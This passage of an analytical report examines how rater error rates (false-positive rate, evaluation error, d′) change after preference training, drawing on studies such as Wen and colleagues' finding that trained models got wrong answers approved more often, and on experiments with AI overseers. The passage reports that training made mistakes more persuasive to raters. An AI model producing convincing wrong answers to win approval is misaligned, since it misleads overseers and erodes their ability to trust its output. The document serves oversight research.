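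These intervals are rough. The true margin of error may be smaller because the comparison uses answers to the same questions, and some questions are hard to judge whichever model answers them. Reusing the same few raters could make it larger, particularly for programming, where ten people did all the rating.

With about 125 correct and 125 wrong answers per model, and correctness near one half, each recovered QA component has a margin of error of about 6 points, before allowing for the extra uncertainty from reweighting. The 10.8-point rise in undetected errors is well outside that margin. The 8.4-point rise in general QA exceeds it by less, and the uncertainty from reweighting could be enough to cover the difference. The 4.8-point fall in correct and approved answers is within the margin, so it may be due to chance. On the same assumptions, the 17-point gap between f and t has a margin of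 about 12 points, so the evidence that raters had become worse than chance is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they approved fewer correct answers than before.

The false-positive rate can also vary without any change in the model being rated. The same initial model took part in both QA comparisons, but its rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The two both-wrong sets contained different questions because membership also depends on which questions the trained model got wrong.

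We can also compare the recovered figures with the result of multiplying the published false-positive rates by the shares of wrong answers. For those shares, we use initial correctness of 52% for QA and 35% for programming, with the reported 1.8-point fall in general QA and no change elsewhere. The multiplication gives rises in undetected errors of 11.6, 12.5 and 11.9 points, while the formula gives 10.8, 9.3 and 14.4. The two methods differ by one to three points, and not always in the same direction. These differences are well within the uncertainty, but it would be a mistake to treat the both-wrong rates as exact values of f for all wrong answers.

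Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters could explain the rise in errors. The evaluation error rate, E, rose for 71% of raters in task-specific QA, 76% in general QA and 90% in programming. Tests of the average change per rater gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain the rise either. In the QA tasks, raters used the full three minutes for both models. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the preference-trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. These checks support the finding that E rose, but they don't show how much of the rise came from undetected errors and how much from wrongly rejected answers.

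### A control trained on true correctness

Reinforcement learning might make answers harder to judge regardless of what it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained other versions of the models with the ground truth as the reward. They rewarded the QA model only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions.

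Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards. These results suggest that the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the rise in accepted errors. They also show that the researchers' training code could improve correctness when the reward depended on it.

If t was above f and neither had changed, higher correctness would have raised approval. So if approval really stayed flat or fell, t or f, or both, must have fallen. For example, if correctness rises from 50% to 60% and f stays at 0.40, but t drops from 0.80 to 0.70, approval falls from 60% to 58%. Undetected errors also fall, from 20% to 16% of answers.

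On the reading questions, the likely cause is weak arguments. The reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments, and unconvincing ones led raters to choose "unsure". An "unsure" counts as not approved, so it would lower both t and f. Some of the control's advantage in false positives may therefore come from arguments that were weak for correct and wrong answers alike. This is less of a problem for the programming control, where raters became more confident and their confidence matched correctness better.

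With 160 questions, the margin of error for a change in approval is about 11 points, so a slight rise or fall can't be distinguished from no change. The control is better evidence that correctness can improve without a matching gain in approval than that training on the truth lowers approval.

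## Several error rates that can move in opposite directions

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, correctness barely changed, so a higher false-positive rate meant more undetected errors. If correctness also rises, undetected errors may not increase, because raters may be missing a larger fraction of a smaller number of wrong answers. Whether "the error rate" rose then depends on whether it means the fraction of wrong answers that raters miss or the fraction of all answers that are wrong and missed.

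### Four rates and their denominators

In the running example, raters let through 200 wrong answers per 1,000 before training and 240 after it. The same two tables give four error rates:

| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate, f** | Undetected errors | Wrong answers | 40% | 60% |
| **Undetected-error share** | Undetected errors | All answers | 20% | 24% |
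| **Wrong share of approved answers** | Undetected errors | Approved answers | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| **Evaluation error rate, E** | Undetected errors and wrongly rejected answers | All answers | 30% | 33% |

Someone studying raters needs f, because it describes how they respond to wrong answers, however rare those are. A company that wants to know how much harm to expect per question needs the undetected-error share. An f of 60% would matter little to the company if the model were wrong once in a thousand questions. A user who has accepted an answer needs the wrong share of approved answers, which is the chance that the answer is wrong. A developer who plans to train on the ratings will probably look at E, the fraction of verdicts that are mistaken, but E is an incomplete guide for that purpose.

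Medical writers use similar names for different error rates. Habibzadeh (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, defines the false-positive rate as false positives divided by everyone tested. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, use "false positive fraction" both for the share of healthy people who test positive and for the share of positive results that are wrong, and distinguish the two by capitalization. One of Habibzadeh's hypothetical tests, given to 1,000 people of whom 200 are ill, correctly flags 190 of the ill and wrongly flags 160 of the healthy. Those 160 errors are 20% of the healthy people, 16% of everyone tested and 46% of the positive results. False-positive rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

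### When undetected errors fall although f rises

The undetected-error share is (1 − c)f. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for the initial and trained models, it falls if (1 − c₁)f₁ is less than (1 − c₀)f₀. Rearranging gives

f₁/f₀ < (1 − c₀)/(1 − c₁).

Undetected errors fall if and only if the number of wrong answers shrinks by a larger factor than f grows. In the running example, f grew by a factor of 1.5 and wrong answers shrank by a factor of 1.25, from 500 to 400, so undetected errors rose.

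Now suppose that training had produced a better model that gets 750 of the 1,000 questions right. Raters approve 80% of its correct answers, as they did before training, and 60% of its wrong ones, so they approve 600 correct answers and 150 wrong ones. The approval rate is 75% and f is 60%, as in the running example, but undetected errors have fallen from 200 to 150. They fell because the number of wrong answers halved, which more than offset the rise in f.

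The condition depends on ratios, so a rise in f given in percentage points can mislead. If f rises from 50% to 55%, wrong answers have to fall by about 9% to keep undetected errors level. If f rises by the same five points from 5% to 10%, wrong answers have to fall by half.

### The odds that an approved answer is correct

Per answer given, raters approve ct correct answers and (1 − c)f wrong ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an approved answer is correct:

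odds = c/(1 − c) × t/f.

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. The first factor is the odds that an answer is correct before anyone rates it. The second, which Grunau and Linn call the positive likelihood ratio, measures how much an approval should raise those odds. If t equals f, the ratio is 1 and an approval carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

For the initial model the odds are 1 × 2 = 2, or two correct approved answers for each wrong one. For the trained model in the running example they are 1.5 × 1.417 = 2.125. The share of approved answers that are wrong is 1/(1 + odds), which gives the 33.3% and 32.0% in the table. Training made an approval weaker evidence of correctness, but it also made more answers correct, and the second change had a slightly larger effect. In the example with 750 correct answers the odds are 3 × 1.333 = 4, so only 20% of approved answers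 are wrong.

Each error rate starts to get worse at a different value of f. With correctness at 60% and t at 85%, undetected errors rise once f passes 50%. The evaluation error rate rises once f passes 52.5%, a higher threshold because raters also rejected fewer correct answers. The wrong share of approved answers rises only once f passes 63.75%. In the running example, f is 60%, between the last two thresholds, so an approved answer is slightly less likely to be wrong than before, but people accept 40 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Whether the extra correct answers are worth that depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is discussed later.

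In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, only the second factor changed. Correctness stayed at roughly 35%, while raters accepted far more of the wrong programs. If the false-positive rates from the both-wrong set hold for all wrong programs, the wrong share of approved programs, calculated from the published rates, rose from about 46% to about 60%.

### Why E is an incomplete guide for training

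Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when a model learns from mistaken verdicts. In the kind of training they analyze, the model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Let w be the probability that the model answers the question wrongly. In their idealized version, w changes over training time τ as

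dw/dτ = −η × (t − f)/σ × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. Every factor except t − f is positive unless the model is always right or always wrong, so the direction of learning depends only on whether the checker approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it does, mistakes mainly slow the learning down. If it approves wrong answers more often, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when t exceeded f and fell when f exceeded t.

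E alone doesn't show which of these cases applies. If raters approve everything from a model that is right 90% of the time, E is only 10%, but t − f is zero and their verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. In the example with 750 correct answers, E is 30% before and after training, but t − f halves from 0.40 to 0.20. In Wen and colleagues' task-specific QA set-up, f exceeded t by an estimated 17 points after training, so further preference training on the raters' verdicts would probably make the model less accurate.

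The equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to win approval. Raters accept some kinds of mistakes much more readily than others, so training on their verdicts could plausibly favor persuasive mistakes even where t exceeds f on average.

### Single numbers that hide the change

Raw approval is 75% after training in both examples, although undetected errors rose in one and fell in the other.

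Rater accuracy, 1 − E, is hardly better. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as an average of the success rates on the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. In one constructed example, 100 of 10,000 people have a condition. A rule that never flags anyone is 99.0% accurate, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 is 94.9% accurate. As a model improves, wrong answers become the rare class, so rater accuracy depends less on whether raters catch them. Suppose correctness rises from 50% to 90%, t from 80% to 85%, and f from 40% to 80%. Rater accuracy rises from 70% to 78.5%, even though raters now miss four wrong answers in five.

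Many evaluations report F1, which combines t with the share of approved answers that are correct:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

F1 uses the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), but not true negatives, which are the errors that raters caught. Baygin and colleagues hold TP, FP and FN at 90, 10 and 10 and raise the true negatives from 0 to 10,000. The false-positive rate drops from 100% to 0.1%, but F1 stays at 0.900. In the running example, F1 rises from 0.727 to 0.756 while f, undetected errors and E all get worse.

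In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using the plain average of t and 1 − f to choose a judge for comparing models. In their simulations, each with three judges of varying quality, this measure picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 61.7% for F1. It also falls in the running example, from 0.70 to 0.625. But it ignores how common wrong answers are, so it doesn't show how many mistakes to expect. Habibzadeh compares two tests with the same balanced accuracy, one with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity and the other with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When a fifth of the people tested are ill, the first test misclassifies 17% of everyone tested and the second 8%.

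Another summary is the approval gain divided by the correctness gain, which is 15/10 = 1.5 in the running example. With fixed error rates, this ratio equals t − f, as Collot and colleagues also point out, so the right benchmark is t − f rather than 1. At the initial model's rates, t − f is 0.40. The example with 750 correct answers has a ratio of 15/25 = 0.6, which is below 1 but 50% higher than it would be if the raters' error rates had not changed.

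The ratio can also match the benchmark when t and f have both changed. If correctness rises to 60% while t falls to 70% and f rises to 55%, approval rises by 4 points and the ratio is exactly 0.40, the same as if t and f had stayed constant. The ratio is also useless when correctness barely changes. With Wen and colleagues' 14.3-point approval gain in programming, a half-point change in correctness would give a ratio of about 29 or −29, depending on whether correctness rose or fell.

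### A high pooled score over uneven errors

Crayton's study of unsupported claims shows that a pooled score can hide differences in error rates between kinds of prompt. In a balanced audit of 288 responses from six language models, 48 for each of six kinds of prompt, the automatic scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt (1 of 38 sound responses) to 33.3% under another (7 of 21).

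Each group had so few responses that chance could explain much of that range, and a test for any difference between the six rates gave p = 0.105. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the reference labels. Because a "positive" here is a flagged response, f corresponds to the scorer's false-negative rate. The scorer missed only 4 of 124 unsupported claims, but 3 of those 4 came from one kind of prompt, which had produced just 10 such claims.

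The effect that shrank from 9.3 to 2.3 points is the increase in unsupported claims when a follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge instead of neutrally asking it to reconsider. It comes from a separate audit of 300 model-question pairs, each tested under several follow-up prompts. The 95% interval is −3.2 to 7.8 for the 2.3-point effect and 1.3 to 12.8 for the scorer's 7.0-point overstatement. Two other comparisons kept their direction, one shrinking from 11.3 to 7.0 points and the other barely changing. So some comparisons can be wrong despite a high pooled F1, and the F1 doesn't show which ones.

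Pooling ratings of the initial and trained models hides differences in the same way. In the running example, the F1 across all 2,000 ratings is 0.743, which does not show that f rose from 40% to 60%.

### More accurate decisions with more false approvals

Accuracy and false approvals also rose together in a test of scheduling software for home-care agencies. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, compared the language model in use, which decides whether to offer a shift to a given caregiver, with a smaller one trained to imitate its recorded decisions. A professional scheduler labeled 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision, and Wang weighted the results to represent 880 cases.

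This compares automated decisions with human labels. Nobody rated answers before and after preference training. The models stand in for the raters, and the scheduler's labels for ground truth.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| **False approvals, out of caregivers the scheduler rejected** | 0.199 | 0.273 |
| **False rejections, out of caregivers the scheduler approved** | 0.098 | 0.024 |
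| **Accuracy** | 0.866 | 0.888 |

The two error rates changed by the same amount, 7.4 points, in opposite directions. Accuracy rose because the scheduler approved more caregivers than they rejected. The published accuracies imply that the scheduler approved about 65%. Per 1,000 decisions, false approvals then rose from about 71 to 97, while false rejections fell from about 63 to 15. The share of approvals that were wrong also rose, from about 11% to 13%. Unlike in the running example, a user who receives an approval is slightly worse off here, although the decisions as a whole are more accurate.

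When Wang instead used the larger model's own recorded decisions as the reference, the false approval rate barely rose, from 21.8% for a fresh run of the larger model to 23.2% for the smaller one. The rise was clear only against independent labels, and those came from one person. Wang notes that people generally select fewer caregivers than language models do, even when all the candidates would suit, so some of the false approvals may have been harmless.

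### The smallest table a study should publish

Medical researchers address these problems with a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) ask for a cross-tabulation of the test results against the reference standard, and for an account of how the study chose its cut-offs and handled indeterminate or missing results. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) provide a version for tests that use AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Even so, fewer than 20% of 114 diagnostic studies in the journal European Radiology reported the cross-tabulation, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*.

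For preference training, the equivalent is the four outcome counts for each model. Crayton likewise asks for all four counts in each condition. Percentages are a poor substitute because rounding loses information. Baygin and colleagues show how to calculate the mix of classes from accuracy and the two class-wise rates. For the initial model's figures of 70%, 80% and 60%, each rounded to a whole percentage, the method gives a correctness anywhere from 45% to 55%, a range as wide as the whole correctness gain in the running example. Counts also show how precise a rate is. An f of 60% has a 95% interval of about 55 to 65% if it comes from 240 of 400 wrong answers, and about 45 to 74% if it comes from 24 of 40.

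A study that oversamples some questions, as Wen and colleagues did, should give the weighted counts next to the raw ones. The table also needs a column for answers left out because they lack a verdict or a ground-truth label, and a note on how the study treated "unsure" ratings. For the running example, the whole table is two rows:

| | Correct, approved | Correct, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Left out |
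|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial model** | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| **Trained model** | 510 | 90 | 240 | 160 | 0 |

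## Whether raters discern less or approve more readily

In the running example, the false-positive rate, f, rose from 40% to 60%, but the counts don't show why. Raters may find the trained model's wrong answers harder to tell from correct ones, or they may approve every answer more readily. Asking raters to be stricter can restore the old error rates if they have only become more lenient. But if the wrong answers have become more persuasive, stricter raters will have to reject more correct answers than they used to in order to catch as many wrong ones as before.

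### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates the two explanations. It assumes that the rater places each answer on a scale by how correct it seems and approves every answer above a threshold. Correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the groups overlap because some mistakes look convincing and some correct answers look doubtful.

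In the standard version, both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of the scale. Put the average wrong answer at 0, the average correct answer at d′ and the threshold at x. Then

f = Φ(−x) and t = Φ(d′ − x),

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution below u. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Subtracting gives

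d′ = z(t) − z(f).

The threshold drops out, so d′ measures discernment alone. Leniency has its own measure, the criterion, which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

θ = x − d′/2 = −[z(t) + z(f)]/2.

At zero, a rater is as likely to approve a wrong answer as to reject a correct one. Negative values mean that the rater leans towards approval. (Researchers usually write the criterion as c, the letter used here for the correctness rate.) For the running example:

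| | t | f | z(t) | z(f) | d′ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial model** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.842 | −0.253 | 1.095 | −0.294 |
| **Trained model** | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.036 | 0.253 | 0.783 | −0.645 |

Discernment (d′) fell from about 1.10 to 0.78, and the criterion for approval loosened as well. With d′ unchanged, an f of 0.60 would have come with a t of about 0.91, not 0.85. Moving only the criterion to its new value raises f from 40% to 54%, and lowering d′ as well brings it to 60%. The looser criterion therefore accounts for about 14 of the 20 points and weaker discernment for about 6. The split is the same if d′ changes first. To get f back down to 40% with the weaker discernment, raters would have to approve only 70% of correct answers, against 80% before.

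Unlike d′, the difference t − f can change even when raters discern as well as before. If greater leniency alone had raised t to 0.91 and f to 0.60, t − f would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.31 with d′ unchanged. Balanced accuracy would have fallen too.

### Whether the raters or the answers moved

A lower θ doesn't prove that the raters changed, because the rates t and f depend only on where the threshold lies relative to each group of answers. The table would be the same if the raters had kept their threshold and training had made correct answers look 0.19 standard deviations more convincing and wrong answers 0.51. A more polished style that made every answer more convincing by the same amount would have the same effect on t and f as a looser threshold.

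An analyst can check whether raters have started approving more readily by giving the same raters a fixed set of answers in both rounds. If they approve the fixed set as often as before, their threshold probably hasn't changed, and the rise in approval probably comes from the new answers.

A change in leniency alone can't explain a rise in t or f and a fall in the other, because a looser threshold raises both. In Wen and colleagues' task-specific reading experiment, f rose and t apparently fell, though the fall was within the margin of error. After training, f also exceeded t, which makes d′ negative. That can't happen at any threshold if raters can still partly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

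Their programming result supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. With 35% of programs correct, the published error rates imply a t of about 0.66 before training. If raters had only become more lenient, t would have risen to about 0.81 as f rose from 0.30 to 0.48, and the share of programs that were both correct and approved would have grown by 5 or 6 percentage points. The recovered change in that share was close to zero, but its sampling error is about as large as the expected gain.

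### Equal variances and confidence ratings

These calculations assume that correct and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they look. If correct answers vary more, a looser threshold raises t by less than the standard formula predicts, and d′ appears to fall even though discernment hasn't changed. In the running example, z(t) rose by 0.195 and z(f) by 0.507. Greater leniency alone could produce both rises if the standard deviation of convincingness were 2.6 times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones. One t and one f per model aren't enough to rule this out.

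Confidence ratings can show whether raters discern less or approve more readily, because each confidence level can serve as a separate cut-off with its own t and f. The five levels that Wen and colleagues used would give four such pairs per model. If the variances are equal, plotting z(t) against z(f) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Raters who only become more lenient stay on the same line, while a loss of discernment lowers the line.

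The pairs also trace a curve of t against f, called the ROC curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This interpretation doesn't require normal distributions. Under the equal-variance model, the area in the running example falls from 0.78 to 0.71.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, shows how the area under the curve and a single cut-off can give different impressions. Experts rated how far they agreed with the system's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs, so f was 56% and t was 90%. The area under the curve was 0.77, about the same as for the initial model in the running example. The experts often rated errors lower than correct outputs, but not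 low enough to count as a rejection. A stricter cut-off would have caught more errors but also wrongly flagged more correct outputs.

### Why better answers alone can raise f

A rater who wants to make as few costly mistakes as possible should take into account how often the model is right. The same slightly odd sentence is stronger evidence of a mistake from a model that errs half the time than from one that errs once in a hundred answers. Let v be the harm of approving a wrong answer relative to the harm of rejecting a correct one. Under the equal-variance model, Bayes' theorem gives the best criterion as

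θ = ln[v(1 − c)/c]/d′.

As correctness rises, θ falls, and the rater should approve on weaker evidence. The initial criterion of −0.29 is the best choice for a rater with v = 0.72. If correctness rises from 50% to 60% and d′ stays at 1.095, that rater's best criterion is −0.66, close to the −0.64 in the table. A sensible response to better answers could therefore account for almost all of the loosening.

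With that criterion and the old discernment, t would be 89% and f 55%. Undetected errors would rise from 200 to 219 per 1,000, even though the model had improved and the rater had made the best use of their information. The rater would be approving more errors in order to reject fewer correct answers.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who take advice from an AI. In its signal detection model, a tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

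### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

People adjust in this way in visual search experiments, where they look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumor in a scan. For someone checking a model's answers, the target is a mistake, and missing it means approving a wrong answer.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a problem Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to in 2005. When the share of simulated bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect even in expert mammographers, who missed 30% of cancer cases mixed into ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cases when cancers were common (trade report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the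 time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, and their threshold shifted by 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) changed by an average of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Small studies tended to find larger threshold shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

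Attempts to reduce the effect also suggest that it comes from a shift in the threshold. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Other researchers explain the misses differently. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people avoided many of the misses when they could correct their last response, which suggests that they had pressed the usual key too quickly. Raters who spend minutes on an answer are less likely to make that mistake. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Such lapses would make raters discern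 less, whatever their standard for approval.

The effect also depends on people knowing or learning that targets are rare. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and experts identified cancerous blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20% during the task. With feedback after each response, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous, the experts less so. Without feedback, the shift was small or absent. In other tasks without feedback, the shift reverses. When blue dots become rare, for example, people start calling purple dots blue. Raters who never learn which answers were wrong could likewise start finding fault with correct answers as real mistakes become rarer, which would lower f.

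It is uncertain how well the prevalence effect applies to preference training. In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, the share of trials with a target differed by at least 25 percentage points. In the running example, the share of wrong answers falls by only 10 points, from 50% to 40%. The effect seems more relevant to a model that is almost always right and whose users know that it is.

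### A checker who lets errors through at a constant rate

Raters can also respond to a better model by spending less time on each answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice for a worker who checks drafts written by an AI. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. Repairing a detected error costs R minutes, and an undetected one costs M minutes later on. The checking time with the lowest expected total cost is

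V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(M − R),

as long as q is above q†. Below that rate, checking costs more than it saves. The probability that an error remains after V minutes is qe^(−V/κ), which equals q†. The share of all drafts with an undetected error is therefore the smaller of q and q†, so it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy until the model is good enough to use unchecked.

In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and M is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%:

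| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Undetected errors, out of all drafts | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 2.8% |
| **10%** | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| **2%** | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| **0.5%** | None | 0.5% | 100% |

Here f rises from under 3% to 100% without any increase in undetected errors. The checker is equally skilled throughout but stops sooner. In the running example, if the rate of undetected errors stayed constant while wrong answers fell from 50% to 40%, f would reach 50%. The remaining 10 points would need another explanation.

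The result depends on strong assumptions. Each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the checker never mistakes a correct passage for an error. The checker also knows q and decides in advance how long to look. If they instead stop at the first error they find, the undetected share doesn't stay constant but rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are. A checker who believes the model errs a tenth as often as it does lets through ten times as many errors, provided q is high enough that they still check. Lijo also derives a break-even price for errors, which the later discussion of costs covers.

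Lijo's experiment used only AI reviewers. A Claude model checked one-page briefs against company filings. Each brief had nine figures and at most one planted error. The instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each undetected error. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but in 96% of those reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. It missed no errors when they were common, because nine lookups covered the whole brief. The experiment therefore couldn't test the prediction that the rate of undetected errors stays constant and above zero.

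It gives better evidence about misplaced trust. When 30% of briefs contained an error and the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the instructions gave the rate as 3% instead, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and let through 9 of the 12 errors, an f of 75%. Across the three versions of this test, the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one. A table of t and f would show a loss of discernment, although the reviewer could still recognize the errors. A study needs to measure time or lookups to tell whether raters have become less able to recognize errors or are checking less.

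### What blinding changes

Raters can relax in response to a better model only if they know, or can guess, which model they are judging. Wen and colleagues hid the model's identity from their raters, and correctness barely changed, so better answers are unlikely to explain the higher f in their study.

Blinding also keeps raters from reacting to a label. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites experiments in which people judged the same content to be less accurate when it was labeled "AI-generated", whether or not it was true. But blinded raters can still react to how an answer is written, and Naito also notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process. If training makes all of a model's answers more fluent, blinded raters may approve more of both the correct and the wrong ones.

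The answers raters have just seen also affect their judgments. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people who had just seen few cancers and received feedback were more reluctant to report one in the next block. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that novices who began with feedback became reluctant to call a cell cancerous, and remained so through a later block in which half of the cells were cancerous. A study that has raters judge all of one model's answers before the other's could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of training.

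Raters who see similar-looking answers from two models in random order will probably apply one threshold to both, and a difference in f would then come from the answers. Son, Park and Hyun, in the *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, gave people two interleaved search tasks and changed how often targets appeared in one. Performance on the other task also changed when the two tasks used identical items, but not when the items differed.

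But that threshold suits the mixture, where 45% of answers are wrong in the running example, compared with 40% for someone who uses only the trained model. A regular user who has come to trust the model may be more lenient than a blinded rater, so the test could understate f in everyday use.

### AI overseers that became stricter

A change in presentation can also make raters less willing to approve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, tested five language models as overseers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or violated one. The overseer saw customer reviews, including one that revealed any violation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account of how the assistant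 had reached its choice. The most elaborate account included a claim that the assistant had verified the requirement that the wrong choice violated.

The study's labels are the reverse of those used here. A "hit" is a rejected error, so the hit rate equals 1 − f, and a "false alarm" is a rejected correct answer, so that rate equals 1 − t. A more negative criterion means a stronger tendency to reject. The pooled results below are for reviews that did not name the restaurant they described, with the rates converted:

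| Assistant's account | f | t | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | About 1% | 61% | 2.42 | 0.80 |
| **Short** | About 1% | 50% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| **Detailed** | About 0% | 40% | 2.66 | 0.70 |
| **Detailed, with the added claim** | About 0% | 40% | 2.68 | 0.70 |

Error detection stayed near its ceiling, and the overseers named the violated requirement in 98% of the errors they caught. But they rejected far more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer, so accuracy fell because their threshold for approval rose, not because they got worse at spotting errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a related problem in AI tools that support human decisions: measures of accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in the user's threshold.

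The shift varied greatly between overseers. One overseer rejected 96% of correct recommendations when given the most elaborate account, up from 58% with no account, while the rates for the two Claude models changed by only 8 and 11 percentage points. Every overseer wrongly rejected fewer correct recommendations when the restaurant's name was added to each review. Confidence did not always help identify errors, since the strictest overseer reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

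Chen and colleagues made the evidence against each wrong choice easy to see, so their results don't show how overseers respond to well-hidden mistakes. The overseers caught almost every error, which left d′ little room to rise and makes it hard to estimate precisely. No people took part, so the study can't show that long explanations make human raters stricter.

### How often people accept wrong suggestions

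In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested 46 people on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered with low confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

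Treating those figures as t and f gives a d′ of about 0.46, well below the trained model's 0.78 in the running example. But they match t and f only loosely. Adopting a suggestion evidently included taking the model's second choice, since 22% of the people who adopted one when the model was wrong still answered correctly. That leaves about 48% who took a wrong suggestion on those questions. On the questions the model got right, 61% of responses were correct, so the gap between accepting right and wrong suggestions is also small by this measure.

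The researchers chose these questions because the model was unsure of them, and the participants were not specialists, so both figures may not be typical. The suggestions did no clear harm on the questions the model got wrong. People answered 25% of those correctly with the suggestions and 19% without them, a difference that chance could explain. Many who accepted a wrong suggestion would probably have answered incorrectly without it.

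## Tracking the same questions before and after training

The false-positive rate, f, can rise just because training fixes mistakes that raters were already catching, as the earlier example of 100 corrected errors showed. An analyst has to track each question before and after training to separate this effect from a change in how convincing wrong answers are.

### Fixed, broken and unchanged questions

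A transition table counts, question by question, how each outcome before training turned into an outcome after it. For correctness alone it has four cells. Suppose the 1,000 questions of the running example divide like this:

| | Trained model correct | Trained model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial model correct** | 450 stay correct | 50 broken | 500 |
| **Initial model wrong** | 150 fixed | 350 stay wrong | 500 |
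| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The totals alone don't show how many answers training fixed or broke. If correct answers rise from 500 to 600, training could have fixed 100 and broken none, or fixed 500 and broken 400. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about model updates in general. The net change is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost, so gains can hide losses. The paper reports losses as a share of the initially correct answers. The 50 losses here would be 10% of those 500 answers, but 5% of all 1,000 questions.

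The next step is to count how many wrong answers raters approved in each group:

| Questions | Initial model's wrong answers approved | Trained model's wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay wrong** | 170 of 350 (48.6%) | 210 of 350 (60.0%) |
| **Fixed** | 30 of 150 (20.0%) | None are wrong |
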